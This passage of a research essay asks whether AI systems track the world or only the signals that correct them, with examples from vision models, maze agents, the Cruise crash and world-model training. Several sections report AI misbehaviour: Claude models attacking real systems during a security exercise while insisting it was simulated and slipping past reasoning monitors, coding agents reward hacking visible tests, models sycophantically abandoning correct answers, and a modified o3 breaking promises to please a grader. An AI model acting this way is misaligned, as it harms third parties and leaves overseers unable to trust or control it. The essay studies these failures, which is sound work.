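Lindsey's later paper, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), tests whether models can report their own internal states. Lindsey found the pattern of activity for a concept, added it to a model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed anything. The best performers, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, detected and named the concept in only about 20% of trials, even at the most favourable settings. They hardly ever reported a concept when Lindsey had not added one.

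In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word into a model's answer and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey also added the word's concept to the model's earlier activity, the model more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it. So its answer depended partly on an internal trace of what it had been about to write, which an experimenter could fake. The more capable models generally did better in these experiments, and later ones may be more reliable. But the experiments didn't test whether being able to report their states helps models correct mistakes about the world.

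### Separating "A asserts x" from "x is true"

Designers could mark the difference between claims and facts in a model's data instead of waiting for the model to develop self-knowledge. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a design for this, with requirements for converting the data but no finished method.

Every record in the training data would take one of two forms. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a program that somebody ran, or a proven statement. Nearly everything else would be a communication act, which records that a particular source said something at a particular time. For example, the Flat Earth Society claims on a web page that the Earth constantly accelerates upward. The training data would record only that the page contained this claim in 2025, which is true even though the claim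 is false.

Whenever the data include "A asserts x", the system must also treat "x is true" as a separate, unobserved variable that may help explain the assertion. A component called the Predictor learns to estimate how probable such variables are, given all the data. Users can then ask how likely x is, not only how likely people are to say it.

The refrigerator gives a small example, with invented figures. Suppose the air is in the safe range 90% of the time. The log says "in range" 98% of the time when that is true and 30% of the time when it is false. Once the log has said so, the probability that the air really is in range is

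(0.9 × 0.98) / (0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.3) ≈ 0.97.

Suppose a second probe, whose errors are independent of the first's, indicates that the air is too warm. If it gives this reading 2% of the time when the air is in range and 95% of the time when it isn't, the probability that the air is in range falls to about 0.38. The system is still certain what the log contains, but it now doubts that the log is true.

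This requires two variables where an ordinary record has one, but it doesn't require Davidson's concept of belief. The design applies the same separation to the predictions that the system releases. It has variables for them, so it can represent a prediction's release, and the effects of that release, separately from whether the prediction is true.

The design depends on the assumptions that the data reveal enough about how the world works, that nobody selected them to produce a particular effect, and that the best explanations of what people say usually include facts about the world. Bengio and colleagues expect the last to hold because a single fact, such as a property of a chemical compound, can explain what many authors wrote in different contexts. That argument is weaker where many authors share a mistake, since a common misconception can also explain what they wrote.

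The Predictor must also learn to interpret "x is true" as people do. If it learned to treat those words as "most experts would say x", the two variables would become the same. Training must also bring the Predictor's estimates close to the ideal ones on the questions people actually ask. Bengio and colleagues want researchers to test these premises, for instance with pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask about a fact or an assertion.

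The design also has its own ground truth, the statements entered in its data as observations. Its mathematics assumes that these are all true, so each has a probability of 1 that no later evidence can lower. Recording "the air was at 7 °C" as a direct measurement therefore makes any error in the probe's reading permanent, whereas recording "the probe read 7 °C" leaves the air temperature an open question. Bengio and colleagues expect such errors to be rare, and propose handling them with checks on the data and more cautious answers.

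### What would settle the question

A mechanism is enough to catch errors that somebody has foreseen, as the melting-ice test shows. New domains are harder, because a mechanism may catch only the kinds of error that its designers or its training prepared it for. A system that can think "this might be wrong" can apply that thought to any representation, so it can look for kinds of error it has never met.

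The best evidence that a system need not know its representations are representations would be a system that corrects itself well across many new domains without representing its own fallibility. Researchers could test its self-correction by giving it unfamiliar errors in unfamiliar tasks and measuring how well it repairs them. To check whether it represents its fallibility, they would have to search its internal activity for states that track its own mistakes, and suppress any they find. If self-correction then got much worse while ordinary performance held up, the system was relying on those states. If it still corrected itself well, that would be evidence that the correction mechanism is enough by itself, unless the search had missed some of those states.

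They would also have to agree on what counts as representing one's own fallibility. A Kalman filter estimates its own error, so it would qualify under a lenient definition, even though it can be written in a few lines of code. Davidson would not count that estimate, and it covers only the quantities the filter tracks. It would be more informative to find a state that can mark any of a system's representations, on any subject, as possibly false. Researchers already know how to suppress features like those for known entities, so they could look for such a state in a language model, suppress it, and test whether the model gets worse at catching unfamiliar errors.

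## What grounded systems do when their expectations and their inputs disagree

A more direct experiment gives a system access to a fact that contradicts its expectation, then records which of the two its output follows. If a good enough connection to the world also lets a system find its own mistakes, the output should usually follow the fact. A Kalman filter resolves such conflicts with a weight that engineers can calculate. Engineers don't program a weight of that kind into a language model, so researchers have to create the conflict and observe the output.

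### Counting the legs of a five-legged puma

A vision language model answers questions about images. In a common design, an encoder turns the image into vectors, and a language model combines these with the question to produce an answer. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) changed one countable feature in images of subjects familiar to these models. They gave 91 animals an extra leg, put a fourth stripe on an Adidas shoe, removed a piece from a chess starting position and added a row to a Sudoku grid. Then they asked neutral questions, such as how many legs the animal had. Earlier tests had often put a false claim in the question, which made it hard to tell whether the image or the wording had caused a wrong answer.

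Five leading models of early 2025 answered every question about the unaltered images correctly. On the altered images, they averaged 17% accuracy, and about three-quarters of their answers fit the familiar version. The 17% average overstates how well they did, because it includes yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, which can be answered with 50% accuracy by guessing. On the other six kinds of image, the average was about 11%, and on animals it was 2%.

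The models' perfect score on unaltered images doesn't show that they counted anything, because they could have answered "four" for every puma from memory. Adding a leg to the image distinguishes counting from remembering, just as the pellet distinguished detecting flies from detecting any small dark thing.

Poor perception explains some of the failures. The models did much worse on car logos (0.4%) than on shoe logos (18%), probably because a logo takes up less of the picture on a car. But a model that simply couldn't see the change would have to guess, and would get about half of the yes-or-no questions right. On questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", the models answered correctly for only about 25% of the altered images, so something was biasing them towards the familiar answer.

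Vo and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to read the number of legs from the output of vision encoders, and it was right 95% of the time. This suggests that information about the extra leg reached the system and was lost at a later stage. But the internals of the five main models are not public, so the encoders probably came from other models. A classifier trained for one job can also pick up information that the rest of the system cannot use.

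Telling the models to double-check, or to rely only on what was in the image, barely helped. Showing them examples of five-legged pumas barely helped either, and some replies expressed doubt about the examples. Adding the subject's name to the picture lowered accuracy by a further two to six points. Removing the background helped most. The share of familiar answers fell by 41 points, from 76% to 35%, but accuracy rose by only 21 points, to 38%, so many of the answers that no longer followed the expectation were still miscounts.

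The expectation can come from the image itself rather than from training. One set of images showed newly invented grids in which the number of marks in each cell followed a regular pattern, except in one cell. The models counted the marks in that cell correctly 22% of the time, and over half of their wrong answers were the number that fit the pattern.

One of the models, o4-mini, was tested a second time with tools for cropping and enlarging the picture. It used them on only 30% of the questions, and its accuracy rose from 23% to 25%. It was more accurate when it spent longer using the tools, which fits Reynolds's prediction that a tool helps when the model uses it.

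People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%. Models trained specifically to count averaged 36%, so training can reduce the problem. The newest models in the study, GPT-5 and Grok-4, made similar mistakes, but both date from 2025, and the scores may be a poor guide to how their successors perform.

### A wrong map or a wrong move

A system can give a wrong answer because it misrepresented the situation or because it represented the situation correctly and then did the wrong thing, and the answer alone isn't enough to tell which. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tries to distinguish the two causes by looking inside a model as it finds its way through a maze.

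GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, received a text drawing of a whole grid, with walls, a goal and its own position, and had to choose one step at a time. At each step, the researchers recorded the model's internal activity just before it began to reason. A small neural network used this activity to predict what was in each cell, producing a decoded map of the grid. The map was correct for roughly 70 to 75% of cells, placed the model and the goal within about two cells of their true positions, and showed walls only vaguely.

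The researchers then worked out the best move on the real grid and on the decoded map, and compared both with the model's move. Suppose the goal is directly to the right and the model goes up. If the decoded map has the goal directly above, the move was right for the map, and the error was in the map rather than the planning. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. The figure was 88% in grids with few walls and 37% in the most maze-like ones, where more of the errors seem to come from planning or from walls that the decoder missed.

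These percentages need a baseline, because there are only four moves and in an open grid two of them often lead towards the goal. A careless move will therefore sometimes suit a slightly wrong map by luck. Across all moves, about 87% were best on the real grid and 82.5% on the decoded map, but if the model had been steering by that map, its moves should have fitted the map better than the grid. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the decoder loses information by choosing a single position for the model and for the goal when the model's own representation is blurred. Counting a move as right if it suited any of several likely positions did raise the score above 87%, but a looser standard would raise it somewhat anyway.

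It is also uncertain whether the model uses what the decoder reads. With Othello-GPT, changing the internal board changed the predicted moves. Here, changing the activity in a single layer, at the positions where the decoder had read the map, had no effect. The moves changed only when the researchers altered every layer at once, at either the symbols for the grid or just before the answer. The method is good for telling a bad map from bad planning, but this first use gives rough estimates.

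Another experiment produced errors that fit neither description. The researchers put a key in the grid but removed the door it opened. The model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its rare wrong moves were towards it. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67% of the time. The researchers conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress from text about games. If so, the model could have had the layout right and planned competently, while part of its behaviour was aimed at something that wasn't part of the task.

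### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless taxi in the next lane, and fled. The taxi, operated by the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, ran over her, stopped, and then drove on with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived, according to The Autopian.

The engineering firm Exponent investigated the crash's technical causes for Cruise. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines Exponent's report with a law firm's into a timeline measured in seconds from the taxi's impact.

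| Time | What the sensors registered | How the software classified it | What the taxi did |
|---|---|---|---|
| −7.7 | A pedestrian on the crossing ahead | Someone who would be out of the way in time | Kept accelerating |
| −4.8 | Her path and the other car's path | Two paths that could meet, with no collision considered | Kept accelerating |
| −2.9 | A camera image of the other car hitting her | No emergency, and it dropped her track a second later | Held its speed |
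| −0.8 | Her body entering the lane, 21.5 feet ahead | No imminent collision until −0.4 | Sped up slightly |
| −0.3 | Something directly in front | A pedestrian for the last time, then mostly "occupied space" | Began to brake, at 19 mph |
| 0 | Contact with the front bumper | A side impact | Ran over her and stopped |
| 1.8 | Her lower legs, in the left-hand camera | An object it briefly detected and never identified | Set off to pull over |
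| 3.8 to 5.8 | The left front wheel spinning | A problem with the taxi's own movement | Slowed, and stopped at 8.8 |

According to the recall filing published by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, the taxi's software responded to a collision by either keeping the car where it was or pulling it out of traffic, depending partly on where the impact was. It inferred the location of the impact from its tracking of nearby objects just before contact. At such close range, the taxi's own body hid most of the pedestrian from the lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi moved off a twentieth of a second after it had stopped. An error in its mapping also contributed.

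Pulling over is reasonable after a sideswipe, so by the grid-world test this was a bad map. But the planning was also at fault if it relied on the label "side impact" and ignored how likely the label was to be wrong. Suppose moving the car with a person underneath is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane. Staying put is better whenever the chance that someone is underneath is more than one in a thousand. The taxi had tracked a pedestrian for over half a minute, recorded another car hitting her a few feet away, lost track of her, and then hit something. Any sensible estimate from those facts would be far above one in a thousand.

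Koopman writes that the taxi behaved as if it had forgotten the pedestrian. This is close to Smith's complaint about the USB stick. The software could follow whatever currently looked like a pedestrian, but when nothing did, it had no lasting record of a particular woman who must still be nearby. Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would have noticed some sort of impact and stopped to investigate. It found no broken sensor or malfunctioning software, but the designers had not prepared the system for a person under the car.

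Cruder signals worked better than the detailed ones. The taxi braked because something was in its way, and it later stopped because a wheel was slipping. Without the wheel-slip signal, it might have kept going for up to 100 feet. Neither signal indicated that a person was there, but each led to roughly the right action.

Remote staff in Arizona also served as an independent check. They connected to the taxi within five seconds, saw the pedestrian land on its bonnet and heard the bumps, but by then the taxi was already pulling over. Cruise later recalled the software in 950 vehicles, according to NHTSA.

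### A model that was told it was in a simulation

A false statement in a system's instructions can also conflict with live evidence. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The models were told in their instructions that the exercise was a simulation without internet access, but they were connected because of a configuration mistake.

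The most concerning case in the assessment is Claude Mythos 5, one of the company's most capable models. Its written reasoning kept describing the internet as an elaborate simulation. When outside security companies reacted to its actions, the model treated them as scripted characters in the exercise. Its reasoning clearly labeled incoming evidence as a sign of the real internet in only three places, about 1% of its actions. It called the evidence part of the simulation 72% of the time and otherwise did not address the question. Yet when Anthropic showed the same pieces of evidence one at a time to fresh copies of the model, the copies judged that 79% of them came from real systems.

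Part of that gap has an innocent explanation. The researchers asked the fresh copies a direct question, whereas the original model was busy with a task and had read instructions saying that everything was simulated. A system with such instructions ought to start out sceptical, but become less so as contrary evidence accumulates. Suppose the model begins 99% sure that it is in a simulation, and each piece of evidence is four times as likely to come from the real internet as from a simulation. One piece leaves the odds at about 25 to 1 in favour of simulation. Four independent pieces multiply the initial odds of the real internet by 4⁴, or 256, which brings them to about 2.6 to 1 in its favour.

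As evidence accumulated that its actions might affect real systems, the model became less likely to acknowledge the possibility. Anthropic paused the record at many points and asked the model about it. Soon after the model committed to its plan, it acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of its answers. About 180 actions later the figure was around 15%, and it then fell to nearly zero for a long stretch.

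The arithmetic assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, but a good enough simulation would produce all of them. The model's explanation was so durable because every realistic detail could be taken as a sign of how good the simulation was. No detail could then count against the explanation, just as no observation could expose a peekaboo unicorn.

Anthropic next edited the evidence and ran the model again from the same points. At one of them, signs of a real system raised the share of runs in which the model said its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. An unambiguous line stating that the machine was on the public internet did stop the model from continuing by the same route, although in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

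On one reading, the model's goal, whatever it was, depended little on whether the target was real, much like the refrigerator whose goal is about its log. Anthropic also found something like momentum. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped the model 90% of the time when it came right before the next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. The model's statements may also have been a poor guide to its internal state. It admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when told its reply was a private note, compared with 13% otherwise.

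Two other models did similar things for different reasons. An unreleased research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and concluded that it was a complete replica. It eventually realised its mistake and stopped, but when Anthropic reran that part, the model usually carried on. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the exercise covered it. Clues that nobody had authorised the attack made Opus 4.7 much less likely to continue, whereas evidence that the target was real, short of an outright statement, had little effect on Mythos 5.

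The false belief could also spread to a monitor. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of dangerous behaviour, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real.

In a reconstruction of the incident, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after saying that the environment was simulated. This time they were right, which makes the result hard to interpret.

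### When the input deserves distrust

A system that always accepted its inputs would do no better, as the drifted probe and the leaping coffee cup showed. This gives the models that answered "four" about a five-legged dog a defence. Suppose that one dog in a million has five legs, and that a glance at a four-legged dog gives a count of five once in a hundred times, because of a tail or another dog behind it. A count of five is then wrong about 10,000 times for every time it is right, so someone who ignored such counts would hardly ever be wrong about how many legs a dog has.

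The defence is limited, because the question was about the animal in the picture, and closer inspection would have shown that the fifth leg was not a tail. Shoes with four stripes exist, so there is little reason to rule them out in advance. In the invented grids, a model could check the odd cell as easily as any other, so it did not need to rely on the pattern. However, Vo and colleagues required a bare number as the answer, so a model could not report that it expected four legs but seemed to detect five.

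Their test can't distinguish a model that weighs its evidence from one that accepts every picture as accurate, since both would score perfectly. An experiment could separate them if distrusting the picture were correct in some cases and wrong in others. For example, it could use toy animals, half with four legs and half with five, so that knowledge of real animals wouldn't help. Two cameras would photograph the toys, one always accurate and the other adding a leg to 90% of its pictures. The model would learn how each camera behaves from labelled examples, then report how many legs each new toy really has.

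When a picture from the good camera shows five legs, the answer is five. When a picture from the faulty camera shows five legs, either the camera added a leg to a four-legged toy, with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, or it showed a five-legged toy unaltered, with probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The toy is therefore nine times as likely to have four legs as five.

| How the model answers | Five legs, good camera | Five legs, faulty camera |
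|---|---|---|
| It weighs the picture against what it knows of the camera | Five | Four |
| It takes its expectation about animals as the truth | Four | Four |
| It takes the picture as the truth | Five | Five |
| It can't count the legs | Unreliable | Unreliable |

The last row needs a control, because a model with poor perception may default to "four" and seem to favor its expectations over its input. The researchers could photograph boards with four or five pegs that match the legs in size and spacing. If a model counts pegs well but legs badly, its perception is good enough, and something about animals is interfering. If the model's internals are accessible, the researchers could also look for the correct count there, strengthen it, and see whether the answer changes.

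Researchers could test whether the count affects what the model does by having it order one shoe for each leg. If the model reports five legs but orders four shoes, its perception and belief are fine, and the fault must lie in its planning or its goal. Rewarding it for ordering the right number of shoes, and then for ordering the wrong number, would help to show which. If it orders five shoes when five is rewarded, it can plan the order, which suggests that the fault lies in its goal.

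Halfway through, the researchers could swap which camera works without telling the model, while still letting it occasionally handle a toy and count the legs directly. The model should change its answers after a few unexpected counts if it treats its estimate of each camera's reliability as something that could also be wrong. If it keeps discounting the camera that now works, it has only shifted its trust from the pictures to its record of which camera to believe.

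## Does correction make a system track the world, or only the signal that corrects it?

The model in the camera experiment learns from labelled examples which pictures to trust, so what it learns depends on the labels. Likewise, in all training, facts can change the system only through a signal such as a reward, a rater's verdict or a test result.

Suppose a refrigerator controller earns a reward whenever its temperature probe reads between 2 and 8 °C, and the probe stays accurate throughout training. The controller learns to run the compressor at the right times. It may have learned to keep the air cool or to keep the reading in range, and nobody can tell which until the reading differs from the actual temperature. The reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box would keep the reading in range, whatever the actual temperature, but that agent was a mathematical ideal. To find out what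 trained systems do, researchers need cases in which the signal and the fact differ.

### An agent that trained in its own simulation

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes one of the clearest cases, an agent trained for a scene from the video game Doom without practising in the game. Monsters across a room throw fireballs, and the player has to dodge them. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute.

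Ha and Schmidhuber first recorded 10,000 games by a player that moved at random. One neural network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers. A second network, the world model, learned to predict the next frame's 64 numbers and whether the player would die. They then replaced the game with the world model and evolved a small controller inside this simulation by selecting the variants that survived longest.

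In early runs, the controller found ways of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing, or made fireballs vanish as they formed. Such movements don't work in the real game. The controller had reached situations unlike those in the recordings, where the world model's predictions were wrong in the controller's favour. The controller also received the world model's internal state as an input, which made such errors easier to find.

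Ha and Schmidhuber tried to remedy this by adding randomness. Their world model gives probabilities for several possible futures, such as one in which a monster fires and one in which it doesn't. A setting called the temperature controls how often the simulation follows the less likely ones. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested each one in the real game.

| Temperature | Average score in the simulation | Average score in the real game |
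|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

For comparison, a player that moved at random averaged 210 in the real game.

At the lowest temperature, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the controller did, so training gave the controller no incentive to dodge. At higher temperatures they did fire, and the same move could lead to different outcomes, so tricks that relied on one exact prediction became unreliable. Dodging still worked, and it works in the real game too. Too much randomness made the simulation so hard that the controller learned less.

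The simulated score was highest where the real score was lowest, so it was no help in choosing a temperature. Ha and Schmidhuber could choose one only because they also ran the controllers in the real game.

### Better simulations and real outcomes

A more accurate simulation reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, according to a proof in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026). The paper calls a model exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies, or ways of acting, in the wrong order. If J is the total reward a policy can expect, this means that for some policies π and π′,

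J_real(π) > J_real(π′) but J_model(π′) > J_model(π).

Suppose an agent can adjust its policy slightly in any direction. If some small adjustment raises the simulated score and lowers the real one, the model ranks the two versions wrongly. If no such adjustment exists anywhere, the two scores rise and fall together, and the model ranks every policy correctly. So every model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or gives them all the same score. The theorem doesn't imply that training will produce the misranked policies, or that the error will lower the real score by much. The paper also derives a planning horizon short enough to guarantee that an agent avoids a weaker form of the problem.

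Agents can now learn a good deal in learned simulations. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) built a simulation of the game Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded play. Their agent never practised in the real game, yet it obtained diamonds there in 0.7% of hour-long episodes, which no earlier agent had done from recordings alone. It made an iron pickaxe, an easier goal, in 29%. The training kept the agent near situations that the simulation could predict well by starting each imagined episode from a recorded one and penalising the agent for straying far from a policy that imitated the human players.

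Real robots also benefit from training with feedback from a world model. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), it raised a robot's average success on four tasks from 43.4% to 75.1%. But these world models generate video and are trained mostly to get the picture right. The difference between a firm grip on a cup and a failed one may show in only a few pixels, so a model can produce a convincing video of the cup rising after a grasp that would have failed. *PlayWorld* (2026) describes training runs in which robots exploited such errors, improving in simulation while getting worse in reality.

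Recordings of skilled demonstrations contribute to this optimism because they contain few failures. In *GroundedDream*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) added recordings of failed attempts and trained the simulator to match what really happened after the same actions. On four real tasks, practising in the corrected simulator rather than the uncorrected one raised a robot's success rate by 12 percentage points. *WorldSample* (2026) kept adding real trials during training and reports 82% success on five real tasks, compared with 56% for a method without a simulator.

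Both approaches use the simulation for practice and real outcomes to correct it. The correction covers only situations like those in the recordings, and Liu and colleagues warn that a robot may encounter different ones as its behaviour changes.

### When a user disagrees

A chatbot gets a different kind of correction when a user objects to its answer. The objection is some evidence of a mistake, because people object to wrong answers more often than to right ones. A model that changes its answer regardless of the facts treats the user's opinion as the standard of correctness.

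*TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) gave models correct solutions to engineering problems, each with a message from a student insisting that the work was wrong. Proprietary models rejected the correct solution on 12.4% of the problems they had solved themselves, ranging from 1.6% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 25.5% for its older Gemini 3.1 Pro. *SPINE* (2026) pressed models for as many as 25 turns, and in one of its tests the share of conversations in which Gemini 3.1 Pro had given way rose from 6% early on to 97% by the end.

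These figures count only changes for the worse, and a model that never gave way would never accept a correction either. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, counted changes in both directions. Four small open models answered multiple-choice questions and then received the message "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" whether they had been right or wrong, so the message carried no information. If a model starts out right on a share a of the questions, abandons a share k of its right answers and corrects a share c of its wrong ones, its accuracy changes by

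(1 − a)c − ak.

Objecting therefore helps if a is less than c/(c + k). When allowed long replies, Qwen3-4B corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers (c) and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones (k), so its break-even accuracy was 76%. It started at 66% (a), and its accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points. When Lee limited replies to 96 tokens, it corrected only 12.3% of its wrong answers and its accuracy hardly changed.

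A model that simply followed the user would have changed right and wrong answers equally often. Qwen3-4B changed its wrong answers three times as often as its right ones, which suggests that its own reasoning influenced the result. But the gain may not come from the objection. The first answer was a single letter with no reasoning, and Lee didn't test whether a model improves when it gets the same room to reason without an objection. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that objections with no content led to right answers being changed to wrong ones, but didn't lead to wrong answers being corrected. Its questions had short factual answers, though, and longer reasoning can fix a calculation more easily than it can supply a missing fact.

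The usual explanation for why models abandon answers when users object is preference tuning, since raters tend to favour answers that agree with them. Researchers can test this on open models by measuring the behaviour after each stage of training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that models that had only been pre-trained mostly kept their answers under a bare objection, while all the later versions abandoned theirs more often. When the objection named another answer, most of the later versions gave up firmly held answers nearly as often as loosely held ones. A model that weighed the objection as evidence would have kept more of its firmly held answers.

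But the raters may not be the main cause. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) compared three model families on three tests and found that preference tuning made models side with the user more in only four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. Most of the tendency was already present after the previous stage, in which models learn to imitate example answers. The two studies' results conflict on pre-trained models. In Yang and colleagues' test, where the objections grew into arguments with citations, pre-trained models abandoned right answers more often than the models later trained from them. Still, a model seems able to pick up the habit of agreeing from examples, before any rater has rewarded it.

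### Tests, programs and proofs

Coding agents get many of their corrections from automated tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. *SpecBench* (2026) gave agents a written description of each task and a set of visible tests, each covering one feature. A second, hidden set combined the features as real users would. All the leading agents did almost perfectly on the visible tests but worse on the hidden ones. The gap between the two scores grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size.

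SpecBench treats this gap as a measure of reward hacking, or earning the reward without doing what it was for. An honest attempt can also leave a gap if it contains mistakes that the visible tests miss. *Countdown-Code* (2026) therefore examines the code as well, rather than taking failure on hidden tests as proof of reward hacking. Whatever the cause, more training on the visible tests won't close the gap, because the program already passes them.

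Training on results that a computer can check has produced some of the largest gains in AI reasoning. In January 2025, DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model that learned from automatic checks of its mathematical answers and programs, without human ratings. During training, its score on a mathematics competition for American high-school students rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned by submitting proofs to Lean, a program that checks every step. It solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

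Raters respond partly to what they already believe and like, so a persuasive mistake can earn a reward. The proof checker Lean accepts or rejects a proof based only on the proof itself and the statement it is meant to prove. Unless Lean has a bug, any proof it accepts is valid, so an invalid proof almost never earns a reward.

Running a program also gives a result that doesn't depend on anyone's expectations, but only for the inputs somebody tries. If a program can receive a million inputs and the tests use a hundred, the rest go unchecked, whereas a proof can cover all million. It is harder for an agent to fit a program, accidentally or deliberately, to new tests written after the program is finished than to tests it could consult while writing it.

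Lean can be this reliable because the validity of a formal proof depends only on symbols. Checking a claim about a refrigerator's temperature would require a sensor, which can drift. Even in mathematics, the statement to be proved may not express what people wanted, as with Smith's program that returned 1 and 14.

A reliable signal also does little to correct behavior it doesn't measure. Two of the model families that Yang and colleagues tested, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, finish with a stage of training on checkable results. During this stage, the share of answers that echoed the user's stated opinion rose from 81.8% to 93.5% in OLMo 3 and from 92.0% to 93.5% in Tülu 3.

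### Truth as what stays stable

*Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) proposes judging claims that no program can check by whether they hold up across settings. This follows Nozick, who held that an objective fact stays the same under all admissible changes of perspective. Lopez-Paz argues that likelihood, which pre-training rewards, is neither necessary nor sufficient for truth. Unlikely things happen, as when someone wins the lottery, and a falsehood becomes likely text if enough people repeat it. If one huge source repeated that the capital of France is Berlin, a model might assign the claim a high likelihood, but encyclopedias, teachers and newspapers would contradict it.

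Lopez-Paz sketches how a language model could apply this. The model lists perspectives that might change the answer to a question, answers from each of them, and keeps only what the answers have in common. If they have nothing in common, it declines to answer.

But a stable answer can be wrong. When Lee made the model OLMo-2 7B respond to the objection without reasoning first, it never changed its answer, although it had been wrong on about 41% of the questions. An objection is only one change of setting, and Lopez-Paz wants many, but a probe that reads four degrees low does so at any time of day, whoever is asking. Lopez-Paz accepts that the perspectives of a single model are not independent. They can expose the effects of wording, but not errors that run through all its training text. Finding those errors requires other models, searches or experiments.

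Good evidence can also be unstable, as one of Lopez-Paz's own examples shows. A quantity X₁ affects Y, and Y affects X₂. In a refrigerator without power, X₁ could be the temperature of the room, Y that of the air inside and X₂ the probe's reading, each measured as a difference from its average. X₁ has variance e², and so does the random part of Y, where e differs from one setting to another. The probe's noise always has variance 1. The best estimate of the air temperature from both sources is

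Y ≈ X₁ × 1/(e² + 1) + X₂ × e²/(e² + 1).

The weight on the reading is 0.2 when e is 0.5 and 0.8 when e is 2. It should vary, because it is the Kalman filter's K, with P equal to e² and R equal to 1. Lopez-Paz regards a relation that varies like this as spurious and prefers to estimate Y from X₁ alone, with a weight of 1 in every setting. But when e is 2, ignoring the probe raises the average squared error from 0.8 to 4.

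Lopez-Paz's rule is safer for a system that can't tell which setting it is in. If the system used the weights for e = 2 when e was 0.5, its average squared error would be 0.65, compared with 0.25 from using the room temperature alone. A system that can estimate e does better by relying on how the probe responds to the air, which also stays stable, and adjusting the weight to match its estimate.

### Varying the signal and the fact separately

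To find out what the refrigerator's controller has learned, its makers could warm the air while holding the main probe's reading at 5 °C, and then hold the air at 5 °C while raising the reading. The controller would need other evidence about the air, such as a second probe, because otherwise it could do no better than follow the reading. Starting the compressor in the first case would show that it follows the air temperature, and starting it in the second would show that it follows the reading. The test has to use situations that the controller didn't meet in training, because a controller trained with a faulty main probe might have learned only to follow the second one.

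Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues ran an experiment much like this on language models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), with the developers' wishes in place of the fact. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described an automatic grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other copy's documents swapped what the grader rewards and what the leaders prefer. Both copies then did coding tasks in which they had to choose between finishing the task and keeping a promise to a supervisor.

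The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when its documents said the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. In this run, more correction made the model's behaviour depend more on what it was told the grader rewarded.

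Højmark and colleagues instilled these beliefs through training because a model that reads about a grader's preference in its instructions may recognise a test and behave accordingly. But training a model to believe one thing can change its other beliefs. They reduced this problem by always giving the grader and the leaders opposite preferences, so that a model couldn't please the grader because it believed the leaders wanted the same thing.

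A similar experiment could replace the leaders' wishes with a fact about the world. One copy of a model would learn that its raters believe a certain mushroom is edible, and the other that they believe it is poisonous. Both would then receive the results of a chemical test, which the researchers would vary independently of the raters' beliefs. A model that tracks the world should change its verdict when the test results change, not when the raters' beliefs do. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment on topics far from the model's training, since a model that follows the evidence about mushrooms may still defer to the user about politics.
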